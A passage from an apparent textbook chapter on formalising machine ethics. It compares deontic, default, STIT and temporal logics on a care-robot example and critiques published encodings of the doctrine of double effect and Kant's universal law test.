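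This logic can also represent the hospital's rules about reporting a wrongful disclosure, which SDL could not. Let *a* stand for "the robot reports a disclosure to the patient". The norms O¬*d*, O(¬*a* | ¬*d*) and O(*a* | *d*) are all true if keeping the information private and making no report ranks first, disclosing it and reporting the disclosure ranks second, and everything else ranks lower. None of these norms follows from the others, and they no longer imply a duty to keep the information private and also report having disclosed it.

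In System E, O *m* does not follow from O(*m* | *d*) and the fact *d*, so the module has to put the facts of the case into the condition, and the designer has to decide which facts belong there. A disclosure that has already happened belongs there, but one that the planner merely intends does not, because otherwise the robot could escape N1 by planning to break it. A dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which Farjami and colleagues included in their comparison, has separate operators for primary and actual duties. After a wrongful disclosure, the robot's primary duty is still to stay silent, but its actual duty is to keep to the minimum.

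### Exceptions and priorities

Dyadic logic can also represent N1 and N2 without contradiction, because a duty that holds given *q* may no longer hold when we add further facts to *q*, but the result is strange. Let *c* stand for "the patient has consented", *r* for "the patient has refused the dose", *s* for "the refusal risks serious harm" and *n* for "the robot notifies the nurse".

```
1  O(¬d | ¬c)              N1
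2  O(n | ¬c ∧ r ∧ s)       N2, for a patient who has not consented
3  O((r ∧ s) → n | ¬c)     from 2, by an axiom of system E
4  O(¬n | ¬c)              from 1, because notifying is disclosing
5  O(¬(r ∧ s) | ¬c)        from 3 and 4
```

Line 5 means that, if a patient has not consented to disclosure, it ought to be that the patient does not refuse a dose when refusing risks serious harm. Nobody wrote that norm. It follows because the ranking treats every case in which N2 overrides N1 as a worse world, as if a norm had been violated. A designer who needs exceptions should use a logic that distinguishes them from violations.

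Horty's default logic does this. A default theory consists of facts, defaults and a priority order. A default has the form *premise* ⇒ *conclusion*. It is a rule for drawing conclusions and is not itself true or false. For the endangered patient who has not consented, the theory is:

```
Facts      r,  s,  ¬c,  n → d
N1         ¬c ⇒ ¬d
N2         r ∧ s ⇒ n
Priority   N2 outranks N1
```

A scenario is a set of defaults that the robot might act on. Horty defines three properties that a default can have relative to a scenario:

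- It is *triggered* if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply its premise.
- It is *conflicted* if they imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if some triggered default of higher priority has a conclusion that, together with the facts, implies the opposite of its own.

A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. (Horty also excludes defaults that support only each other, but there are none here.) With two defaults there are four scenarios to check:

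| Scenario | Binding defaults | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| No defaults | N2 | No |
| N1 | None | No |
| N2 | N2 | Yes |
| N1 and N2 | None | No |

The facts include the premises of both defaults, so both are triggered in every row. N1 is always defeated, since N2 outranks it and notifying the nurse implies disclosing. In the scenario with only N1, N2 is conflicted, because a robot that discloses nothing cannot notify the nurse. In the last row the two conclusions contradict each other, so both defaults are conflicted. Only the scenario with N2 alone is stable, so the robot ought to notify the nurse.

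If the risk is not serious, N2 is not triggered, so N1 binds and the robot must not call. In SDL, by contrast, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If neither norm outranked the other, N1 alone and N2 alone would both be stable. The theory would then leave the choice open, as GRACE does when two of its rules are unranked.

N3 can be added to the theory as *d* ⇒ *m*. Notifying the nurse implies disclosing, which triggers N3, so the only stable scenario now contains N2 and N3. N3 therefore still binds when N2 has overridden N1, which the prose left open.

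Default logic handles violations less well. If the robot has wrongly disclosed, *d* is a fact. N1 is then conflicted and drops out, so the theory no longer shows that the robot did anything wrong. A specification that needs both exceptions and duties after a violation must combine defaults with something like the dyadic operator, or keep a separate record of broken norms.

Two other families of logic work directly with rules. In input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, a norm is a pair (*a*, *b*), read "if *a*, then *b*". The facts are the input, and the obligations the pairs produce are the output. Facts do not automatically become obligations. Benzmüller and colleagues consider the framework suitable for law partly because it can separate rules that define something from rules that require something. A defining rule might state that a call to the nurse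 counts as a disclosure.

Defeasible deontic logic, by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, builds each conclusion step by step. A conclusion holds if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule. The logic also has rules that can only block a conclusion, and chains of obligations such as "do not disclose, and failing that, report the disclosure". The method is fast because it does not compare whole scenarios, and in the propositional version computing time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

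### Who has to act

In all these logics, O *n* can mean that the call ought to happen without assigning it to anyone. STIT ("sees to it that") logic adds agents. It represents time as a tree that branches towards the future, and a history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories that are still possible into groups. The agent can select a group but not a single history within it, because other agents and chance determine the rest. An agent sees to it that *p* if *p* holds in every history of the group it selects.

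Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give the example of a car that changes lanes because it hits a slippery patch, and so does not see to it that it changes lanes. A stricter "deliberative" version of the operator also requires that *p* could have turned out false. Without that condition, every agent would count as seeing to it that two and two make four.

Horty defines a utilitarian ought by giving each history a value. One choice is better than another if, whatever the other agents do, its outcomes are never worse and are sometimes better. A choice is optimal if no other choice is better, and an agent ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal choice guarantees *p*. Suppose the care robot can call or wait, and the nurse can stay near the phone or leave the ward. Waiting has some value if the nurse stays, because the nurse may look in anyway.

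| | Nurse stays | Nurse leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot calls | 10 | 1 |
| Robot waits | 5 | 0 |

Calling is better in both columns, so the robot ought to see to it that it calls. It has no duty to see to it that the nurse comes, because it cannot guarantee that. If calling an absent nurse were worth −1 because the ringing upsets the patient, neither choice would be better in both columns, and the robot would have no duty to call even if the nurse almost always answers. The definition ignores probabilities, so some work on learning agents uses expected value instead.

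In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues propose combining Horty's utility-based ought with a second operator based on legal duties, so that an agent's preferences reflect rules as well as outcomes. They express the combination in IDP, a system that stores knowledge in an extended first-order logic and can draw inferences from it.

### The hospital robots

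Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello mechanised Horty's logic, using axioms by Yuko Murakami. Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrate it with two robots in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, whom it could kill to provide organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain, whose costly medication it could delay to save money. They rate the four possible outcomes:

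| Life support | Pain medication | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | On time | +!! |
| Continues | Delayed | − |
| Ends | On time | −! |
| Ends | Delayed | −!! |

The overseers can choose from four ethical codes. Code J obliges the first robot to end life support, and J* also obliges the second to delay the medication. Code O forbids the second robot to delay the medication, and O* also forbids the first to end life support. The overseers check whether the best outcome provably follows from each code, and find that it follows only from O*. Code O is not enough because it contains no norm for the first robot.

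The proof assumes that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation to do something is stringent if the robot is also obliged to see to it that it has that obligation. Bringsjord and colleagues present this as a more demanding kind of duty. In Horty's logic, however, an agent's duties at a given moment are the same in every history through that moment, so every choice guarantees that the agent has them, and every duty is stringent. The proof therefore assumes that the robots do everything they ought to do. It is useful for choosing a code because it exposes the gap in O, but it is no evidence that a real robot will obey O*.

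### What driving rules imply

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used Horty's logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for self-driving cars. One rule is that right-of-way is given, not taken. Under their first formula, each car must see to it that it does not proceed unless every other car has given way. A car skidding through a junction cannot avoid proceeding, so its remaining duty is to make all the others give way.

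They rejected this as unreasonable and wrote a duty to ensure that a car never proceeds without having been granted right-of-way. But the new formula also amounts to "do not proceed, or have right-of-way", so their theorem still applies, and the skidding car now has a duty to see to it that it is granted right-of-way.

RSS makes a car responsible only for its own collisions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others, for example by braking repeatedly until the car behind brakes too and a third car runs into it. This is a reasonable criticism, but their formula for facilitating an accident is too narrow to cover the example. It requires the car to see to the accident, which means the accident would happen whatever the other drivers did, but in the example the accident depends on how they react.

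They also wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a given duty. The program represents the controller as a set of states with weighted transitions between them, finds the optimal actions and checks whether all of them guarantee the required result. In a published controller for merging onto a highway, the duty never to collide failed in every state except one, in which the car had abandoned the manoeuvre. In the other states, another driver could hit the car, so it could not guarantee that it would avoid a collision. For the same reason, the car had no duty to avoid collisions even given that no collision ever happens. In system E, which does not represent agents, the corresponding formula O(*p* | *p*) is an axiom.

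A modified model included a second car that normally avoids collisions. At the point of merging, the first car had a duty not to collide in the next step, because the weights made yielding optimal. With different weights, not yielding also became optimal, so the duty disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively. A designer can therefore use the program to see which duties a set of weights creates, but somebody still has to judge the weights and check separately that the car fulfils the duties.

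### Deadlines and duties that last

The care robot's deadline fits into temporal logic with an O in front of the time limit:

□((*r* ∧ *s*) → O ◇[0,10] *n*)

Whenever a patient refuses a dose and this risks serious harm, the robot ought to notify the nurse within ten minutes. The formula does not specify what the robot should do if it misses this deadline. Late notice is better than none, so the designer needs another norm requiring the robot to notify the nurse at once if the deadline has passed and it has not yet done so.

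For lasting duties, the order of O and □ matters. O□¬*d* is a duty never to disclose, while □O¬*d* means that at every moment the robot has a duty not to disclose at that moment. After one disclosure, the robot can no longer fulfil the original O□¬*d*, but under □O¬*d* it still has a duty not to disclose again.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that Horty's logic does not guarantee that an unmet duty carries over. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, it does not follow that they ought to go tomorrow, because after a bad choice today, the best choices tomorrow may not include the visit. They prove that a duty to bring something about eventually does persist if the agent chooses optimally and could not have brought it about at once. But in that case, the optimal choice has already guaranteed the result, so nobody can break the duty that persists. To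 make a missed visit carry over, the designer has to assign values that make tomorrow's visit the best remaining option.

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine SDL with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". They tested it on data about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and about loan approvals. They wrote five properties for each system and checked them with the solver Z3. They report that COMPAS failed three and the loan system failed two.

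Most of these failures do not show what they seem to show, because the formulas do not match the prose. Forbidding *p* means requiring ¬*p*, and the opposite of "if *p*, then *q*" is "*p* and not *q*". Priya and Rao define the sensitive attribute as being African-American in the COMPAS data and being female in the loan data. Four of their properties then have these meanings:

| Property in prose | Formula | What it requires of every person |
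|---|---|---|
| COMPAS must not label people as reoffenders based on sensitive attributes. | ¬P(*sensitive* → *labelled*) | The person is African-American and has no such label. |
| COMPAS must not label people who have no prior offences. | ¬P(¬*priors* → *labelled*) | The person has no prior offences and no such label. |
| The loan system must not base decisions on sensitive attributes. | ¬P(*sensitive* → *approved*) | The person is a woman and does not get the loan. |
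| The loan system must decide every application. | O(*approved* ∨ ¬*approved*) | Nothing, because the formula is always true. |

Any ordinary data set would fail the first three, no matter how fair its decisions were. The remaining COMPAS failure concerns a duty to assess people without using sensitive attributes. The program reads "assessed" from a column that records whether the person reoffended, so the formula requires everyone who is not African-American to have reoffended.

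The other failure in the loan data is more informative. The property requires that applicants with similar credit scores and incomes get the same decision, and the formula expresses this. The failure is evidence that the recorded decisions were inconsistent. Priya and Rao interpret it as a disparity between men and women, but gender does not appear in the formula. They acknowledge that their method checks recorded decisions, not how a model reaches them.

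Comparing two people is still the right approach, because whether a decision was based on race depends on what would have happened to someone who differed only in race. A formula about one person cannot express that. Back-translation would have exposed all four faulty formulas before anyone ran the solver.

### Comparing logics on the same norms

A designer who is unsure which logic to use can try several in LogiKEy, a framework that Benzmüller and colleagues published in 2020. It has three layers: logics at the bottom, the norms of a law or ethical theory in the middle, and concrete cases at the top. Each logic is a short set of definitions in a theorem prover's higher-order logic. System E takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, and Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in the prover's logic. If a case gives an absurd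 result, the designer can change the norms or replace the logic, then rerun the case. The tools can check whether the norms are consistent, whether a duty follows from them and whether an action complies, although a check may end without an answer.

The choice of logic can also influence which moral claims enter a specification. In Farjami and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o revised the argument about the confused patient who refuses life-saving treatment, and the kind of premise it added varied with the logic. With Carmo and Jones's logic, it added that the duty to promote wellbeing "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. With first-order logic, it added that a refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks mental competence. A clinician might accept one premise and reject the other.

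Across all successful runs, Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average solving time and first-order logic the longest, so a richer logic is not necessarily slower in practice. The table lists the main options and their worst-case complexity, where known.

| What the designer needs | Logic | Tool support | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent duties, with no violations or exceptions | SDL | Isabelle/HOL and the prover Leo-III, through LogiKEy | Decidable in the propositional version |
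| Duties after a violation | Dyadic logics, such as system E | Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III, through LogiKEy | System E is decidable. |
| Exceptions and priorities | Horty's default logic | LogiKEy's 2020 library does not include it. | Checking every scenario doubles the work with each added default. |
| Legal definitions alongside duties | Input/output logic | Early experiments in Isabelle/HOL | The simplest version needs one propositional check per rule and one for the result. |
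| Fast reasoning with ranked rules | Defeasible deontic logic | Dedicated reasoners, such as SPINdle | Proportional to the number and length of the rules, if they are propositional |
| Agents and their choices | STIT with Horty's ought | Arkoudas's prover, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker | The model checker's work can double with each symbol added to a formula. |
| Deadlines and lasting duties | Deontic temporal logic | Z3, for recorded data | Priya and Rao cite results from PSPACE to EXPTIME-hard, so large specifications may be infeasible. |

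### Can rules capture morality?

All these logics assume that somebody can write the norms down. John McDowell denied this in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that no set of rules captures what a good person understands, and that any rules, however carefully written, will be clearly wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Dancy argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, a patient's distress is normally a reason for the care robot to stop reminding them about a dose. But if the distress is a symptom of missing that drug, it is a reason to remind them again.

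Horty replies in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that reasons can vary in this way even if the principles stay the same. In that theory, a fact is a reason if it triggers a default, and one default can exclude another from consideration. The care robot could have a default against reminding distressed patients, a second that excludes the first when the distress is a symptom of the missed drug, and a third in favour of reminding those patients. Distress then counts against reminding one patient and in favour of reminding another, although the defaults never change.

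This is a good answer to the argument that principles must be useless because reasons vary. It is a much weaker answer to McDowell, because someone has to think of the symptom and write the exclusion. Until they do, the robot applies its default to the unforeseen case, and no consistency check will find the mistake. Defaults do make the mistake easier to correct, since the designer can add an exception without rewriting the existing rules.

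A care robot also doesn't need a complete moral theory. It delivers medicine on a ward, where a list of defaults may cover nearly every situation and a nurse can handle the rest. This works only if the robot can recognise when to call the nurse. If nobody has listed the symptom, the module receives the same input whether a patient is distressed because of a missed dose or simply wants to be left alone.

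## Formalising an ethical principle: the doctrine of double effect

Each of the care robot's norms covers one kind of event, such as a refused dose. An ethical principle is meant to cover any situation, including those nobody foresaw, so its formal version has to define general notions such as intending a harm or using it as a means. The doctrine of double effect is a good test case because several groups have formalised it and applied it to versions of the same problem.

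### The doctrine in words

The doctrine comes from Catholic theology and concerns acts with both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as five conditions:

- The act is not itself forbidden.
- The good outweighs the harm by more than some set amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects.
- The harm is not a means to the good.
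- The agent would rather not have had to act.

Their formal version omits the last condition because it requires reasoning about how the agent would have preferred things to be, which is hard to compute.

The usual test is a pair of cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for several people who cannot escape. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the agent can push someone into its path, which will kill that person and stop the trolley. The number of deaths is the same, but people in psychological studies mostly approve of the switch and not of the push. The doctrine explains this difference, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the others, whereas the push saves them by using the victim.

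### The calculus and its operators

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write these conditions in the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, a set of first-order axioms about how events change the world. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as *dead(P3)*. *Holds(f, t)* means that fluent *f* is true at time *t*, and *happens(e, t)* means that event *e* occurs at *t*. The calculus adds operators for duties and mental states:

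- O(a, t, σ, φ) means that in situation σ at time *t*, agent *a* ought to see that φ.
- I(a, t, φ) means that *a* intends φ. K and B, for knowledge and belief, work the same way.

Ordinary predicates cannot correctly represent what an agent knows. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic permits replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", which implies that the agent does know Moe is the killer, a contradiction. The operators prevent this by blocking the replacement.

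The operators get their meaning from rules of inference rather than from possible worlds. Under one of these rules, an agent intends to fulfil a duty if it has that duty in some situation and believes both that it is in that situation and that it has the duty.

### The clauses

Let Γ be the background knowledge. Γ ⊢ *p* means that *p* is provable from Γ, and Γ ⊬ *p* means that it is not. The number μ(*f*, *y*) is the value of fluent *f* at moment *y*, H is the last moment considered, and γ is the threshold. Slightly simplified, agent *a* may perform act α at time *t* if:

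- **F1.** Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
- **F2.** Γ ⊢ Σ μ(f, y) for effects that α starts − Σ μ(f, y) for effects that α ends > γ, summed over every moment *y* up to H
- **F3.** Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good effect *g*, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect *b*
- **F4.** Γ ⊢ ¬(Holds(b, t₁) ▷ Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad effect *b* and good effect *g*

F1 means that nobody can prove there is a duty not to perform the act. The article prints an extra ¬ before the O. Read literally, the printed formula passes acts that are provably forbidden and fails acts that are provably not forbidden.

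F3 differs from the prose condition that the agent "intends only the good effects". It requires a provable good intention and no provable bad ones, so an agent with a provable good intention passes even if it also has bad intentions that nobody has recorded.

The symbol ▷ in F4 means "is a means to". One effect is a means to a later one if the later effect no longer happens once every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in the earlier effect is deleted from Γ. For example, if a thrown stone breaks a window, deleting the formulas about the stone leaves the window whole. The printed formula is again the wrong way round, since it keeps the formulas about the stone and deletes the rest. The published results fit the prose, so both errors are probably misprints, but a programmer who copied the formulas would build the wrong module.

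### The switch and the footbridge, clause by clause

In the simulations, two people, P1 and P2, stand on the main track. A third person, P3, may die to save them. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5. Γ includes a duty to save P1 and P2.

| Clause | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| F1, act not forbidden | Passes. Γ contains no ban on switching. | Passes. Γ contains no ban on pushing. |
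| F2, enough net good | Passes. One death instead of two is a gain of 1. | Passes, with the same gain. |
| F3, intentions | Passes. The agent intends to save P1 and P2, and nothing proves that it intends P3's death. | Passes, for the same reasons. |
| F4, harm not a means | Passes. Without P3, the trolley still leaves the main track. | Fails. Without P3, nothing stops the trolley. |

The background knowledge contained 39 formulas for the switch case and 38 for the push case. Simulating the events took between 0.59 and 1.12 seconds per run. The prover checked F1 and F3 for both cases in a total of 0.57 seconds. Checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

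F2 gives these results only on a charitable reading. It counts only effects that the act starts or ends, which excludes deaths that the act prevents. On a literal reading, diverting the trolley causes one death and has no benefit, so it fails F2. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran each simulation with and without the act, so they presumably compared the two outcomes.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also discuss the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases where harm is a means but the act still seems permissible. In one such case, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. Triple effect permits diverting the trolley as long as the agent does not intend the harm. They list it among "increasingly stronger versions" of the principle, but it is a weaker test because it drops F4. In their simulation,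 F4 is the only clause that the push fails, so triple effect would permit the push. A defender of triple effect could reply that someone who pushes a person in front of a trolley does intend harm. But the simulated agent cannot have that intention, because its only relevant intention comes from the duty to save P1 and P2.

### HERA: would the benefit survive without the harm?

HERA is a software library for robots that can apply several ethical principles to the same situation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a situation by listing the possible actions, an equation for each consequence, a value for each action and consequence, and what the agent intends by each action. The switch case takes two equations:

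```
one_dies  := switch
five_die  := not switch
```

The one death is worth −1 and preventing the five deaths is worth +5. HERA permits an action if it meets five conditions:

- The action's own value is not negative.
- The agent intends no negative consequence.
- The agent intends at least one positive consequence.
- No negative consequence is a "but-for cause" of a positive one.
- The values of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

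A harm is a but-for cause of a benefit if both occur and setting the harm to false in the model would remove the benefit. Setting *one_dies* to false leaves the five alive, so the death is a side effect. The sum is 4, and HERA permits the switch.

Lindner and colleagues did not work through the footbridge case, but their definitions give a verdict for any model of it. Here is a natural one:

```
hit       := push
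stopped   := hit
dies      := hit
five_die  := not stopped
```

HERA permits the push if the −1 is assigned to *dies*, because the victim's body stops the trolley whether or not the victim dies. It forbids the push if the −1 is assigned to *hit*, because without the collision the five die. HERA's own trolley example assigns the −1 to the death, and following that convention here permits the push, a verdict most people reject. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, in which a harm can be so close to the means that separating them looks like a trick.

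But-for causes create another problem when the victim would have died anyway. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a boat will sink and drown all four people on board unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. HERA permits this because that person dies either way, so the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. For the same reason, HERA leaves the death out of the final sum. Even if the others could swim to safety, HERA would let the crew drown that person just to save the cargo.

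### Answer sets: tracing the events

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) rejects but-for causation because it fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle that Billy would otherwise have broken. Her throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. The paper's program therefore follows the chain of events that actually happened. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules.

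The formalisation defines prevention separately. One event prevents a second if it removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second never happens. An event is undesirable if it takes away a right, such as the right to life. An act is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event, and this rule decides the footbridge case.

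In the program's run of the footbridge case, the victim lands on section 2 of the main track. At time 2 the trolley hits them and derails, which prevents the crash with the five workers on section 4. The rule applies, so the push is impermissible. In the switch case, throwing the switch prevents that crash. The trolley hits the person on the side track at time 4, but this prevents nothing, so throwing the switch is permissible.

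The three encodings require different inputs and can give different verdicts even on the switch case. The table also includes a variant with one person on each track.

| | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | HERA | Berreby and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of intentions | Derived from duties in Γ | Listed by hand for each action | None. Using a harm as a means counts as intending it. |
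| Source of values | A number for each fluent and moment | A number for each action and consequence | Rights, and the number of people affected |
| Test for a means | Remove the people and things involved in the harm | Set the harm to false | Follow the chain of events |
| Pushing one to save several | Forbidden | Depends on which consequence has the −1 | Forbidden |
| Diverting the trolley from one person to another | Forbidden, since 0 is less than 0.5 | Forbidden, since the sum must exceed 0 | Permitted, since the harm is not greater than the good |

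A later version of the Berreby framework, presented in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017), no longer distinguishes between the two trolley cases. It keeps only the rule against a bad event that causes a good one. The footbridge crash prevents a bad event and causes no good one, so the rule does not apply. The framework's rule for weighing good and bad effects also ignores prevented deaths, so both the switch and the push score −1 and should be impermissible. But as printed, the doctrine refers to that rule by the wrong name, so the rule never takes effect and both acts are permissible. A modeller can restore the distinction by adding an event such as "five people survive", but only if they know it is needed.

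### Redescribing the plan

The smart home that would not evacuate its occupants from a fire in the dark used HERA's version of the doctrine. Dennis and Fisher had assigned "the lights are on" a value of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety +10. The occupants needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad effect was the means to a good one, which the doctrine forbids. The model also listed the lights being on as an intended consequence, which broke the condition on intentions.

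The developers could not agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have no negative value and the electricity helps nobody to escape, so the house can evacuate. This is sensible for a house on fire, but moving the −1 one step down the chain of consequences also makes HERA permit the footbridge push, and the doctrine does not show which of the two moves is legitimate.

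The care robot has the same problem. When it calls the nurse about an endangered patient who has not consented, the nurse learns about the refusal. This disclosure is both the bad effect and the means of getting help, so the doctrine forbids a call that N2 requires, unless the designer records the loss of privacy as a separate consequence of the disclosure.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is harder to get around, because it removes the person or thing, not just the effect. Under it, P3's death is a means wherever the −1 is assigned. But the test would also keep the occupants in the burning house, even after the redescription, if the formula for the electricity mentions the lights. They accept that their definition is "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt, good enough for the trolley experiments.

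Berreby and colleagues' more general reply is to describe the world without any ethical terms and apply the ethical rules afterwards. They criticise an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for labelling the footbridge killing as intentional in the description of the case, which gives the program the answer in advance. Keeping ethical terms out of the description makes it harder to adjust the facts to suit a verdict, but the modeller still decides what counts as one event. In their model, a single crash both stops the trolley and kills the victim. If the model instead treated the death as a separate event, following a crash that only injured the victim, the crash would violate no right and the death would prevent nothing, so the rule would permit the push.

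### Whose intention, and how much good?

The doctrine depends on intention, so it can permit an action by one machine and forbid the same action by another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of the cars has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine forbids that car's action but permits the other's, so an observer who sees only the cars' behaviour cannot apply it.

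They therefore require a "gray box", a system that reveals at least its intentions and prohibitions. They consider a complete black box impossible to verify, because anyone who asks what it intends has to trust its answer. They also reject inferring a system's intentions from its utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people don't intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. Intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, and they leave open how the two combine.

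A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. It meets the requirement easily because the goal is its intention. For such planners, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define a means as an effect that one action in the plan depends on before a later action produces the benefit. If the plan is a single push, no action depends on the victim's death, so this definition permits the push even though their main definition forbids it.

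*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) extends the doctrine to self-sacrifice and changes the first two conditions so that the agent only has to believe that the act is not forbidden and does enough good. This is reasonable for a robot with imperfect sensors, but a care robot with a wrong drug table could harm a patient and still comply.

None of the three groups derives the threshold from anything. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the benefits must outweigh the harm "by a significant amount", but with deaths worth −1 each and counted once, a threshold of 0.5 requires a net saving of just one life. A threshold of 1 would forbid even the switch in their simulation. F2 adds up values over every moment up to the horizon, so a death counts ten times as much over ten moments as over one, while the threshold stays the same. A designer who extends the horizon to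 make the test stricter may therefore also make the threshold easier to pass.

The values matter as much as the threshold. Berreby and colleagues' 2017 article compares three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The doctrine forbids Gamma, even though Gamma has the best balance of cures over deaths, because 30 of the cured patients survive only through organs from the 30 who died. Whether it permits Alpha depends on the definition of a good event. If good events are those that help someone, Alpha scores 15 − 20 and the doctrine forbids it. If good events are those that respect the right to life, the 65 unchanged patients count in Alpha's favour and the doctrine permits it, although every patient's outcome is the same under both definitions.

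HERA's developers reply to such doubts by giving the robot several principles, so that it can hesitate and ask a human when the principles give different verdicts. The robot can also learn values from people's reactions. In one example, it starts out unsure whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, its confidence that double effect permits the act rises from 50% to 80% for baking and falls from 50% to 20% for killing. The robot learns only the values this way, and a human still has to write the causal equations and the intentions.

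### A harder principle: Kant's universal law

A principle passes Immanuel Kant's universal law test only if everyone could act on it without contradiction. If everyone in need of money made false promises to repay loans, nobody would lend, so the false promise fails. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented this test in Isabelle/HOL on top of Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic. The input is a maxim (C, A, G), read "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". A maxim is prohibited if it would no longer achieve G once everyone followed it.

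Singh's program proves that lying is wrong, given the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. It permits joking, because a joke does not need anyone to believe it. It also permits lying to a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reaches the same conclusion by arguing that such a murderer is already deceiving you. But according to a comment in the proof, the proof does not use the assumptions Singh took from Korsgaard, so it does not test her argument.

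Singh also found that the test becomes inconsistent unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Philosophers had not discussed this restriction. The finished system passed all eight of Singh's tests for agreement with the Kantian literature, while an earlier formalisation passed two and the plain logic passed none. Singh used the tests during development, so the results are not independent evidence of that agreement.

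The program cannot determine which maxim describes an act. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie for money" passes the test because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. Excluding this maxim requires a rule about which circumstances are morally relevant, and Singh does not provide one. The problem of translating real situations into maxims also remains unsolved.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, removes circumstances from the maxim to prevent such tailoring, and derives prohibitions on false promises, murder and never helping anyone. The proof about promises assumes that people believe a promise to repay only if nobody anywhere makes a false one. In reality, people still trust promises when some are broken, and Olson plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most". The formula for the duty to help oddly requires helping someone in order to have leisure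 time, because the definition of obligation keeps the purpose of the rejected maxim.

Olson acknowledges that the description of the act can still change the verdict. Murdering a rival to get a job fails the test, but the same act described as "destroying a collection of cells" might pass. Double effect at least starts from a model of what will happen, which other people can check against the facts. The universal law test also needs a model of a hypothetical society in which everyone follows the maxim, which nobody can check by observation.

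## Specifying the module with scores and penalties

HERA adds up values but still classes each action as either permitted or forbidden. Many norms can be broken to different degrees. For example, a robot that should keep a metre away from people does worse at 20 centimetres than at 90. A module can instead measure how badly each action breaks each norm and steer the agent towards smaller violations, as the mechanical conscience of Batzorig and colleagues does.

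### Score, deviation and correction

Each norm *i* has a satisfaction function φ_i, which returns a number for a state *x*, an action *u* and a context, such as the regulations in force. The action satisfies the norm if the number is zero or more; a negative number is a violation, and its magnitude measures the severity. For the distance norm, φ could be the distance in metres minus one. The admissible set contains every combination of state and action for which no φ is negative.

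Batzorig and colleagues combine these numbers in two ways, with a weight α_i for each norm:

Γ = Σ α_i φ_i

Ψ = Σ α_i max(0, −φ_i)

If an action scores +5 on one norm and −1 on another, and both weights are 1, its conscience score Γ is 4, even though it breaks a norm. An action that scores +1 on both norms breaks neither but gets only 2. The deviation Ψ avoids this problem because it ignores surpluses. It is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so a designer should base decisions on Ψ rather than Γ.

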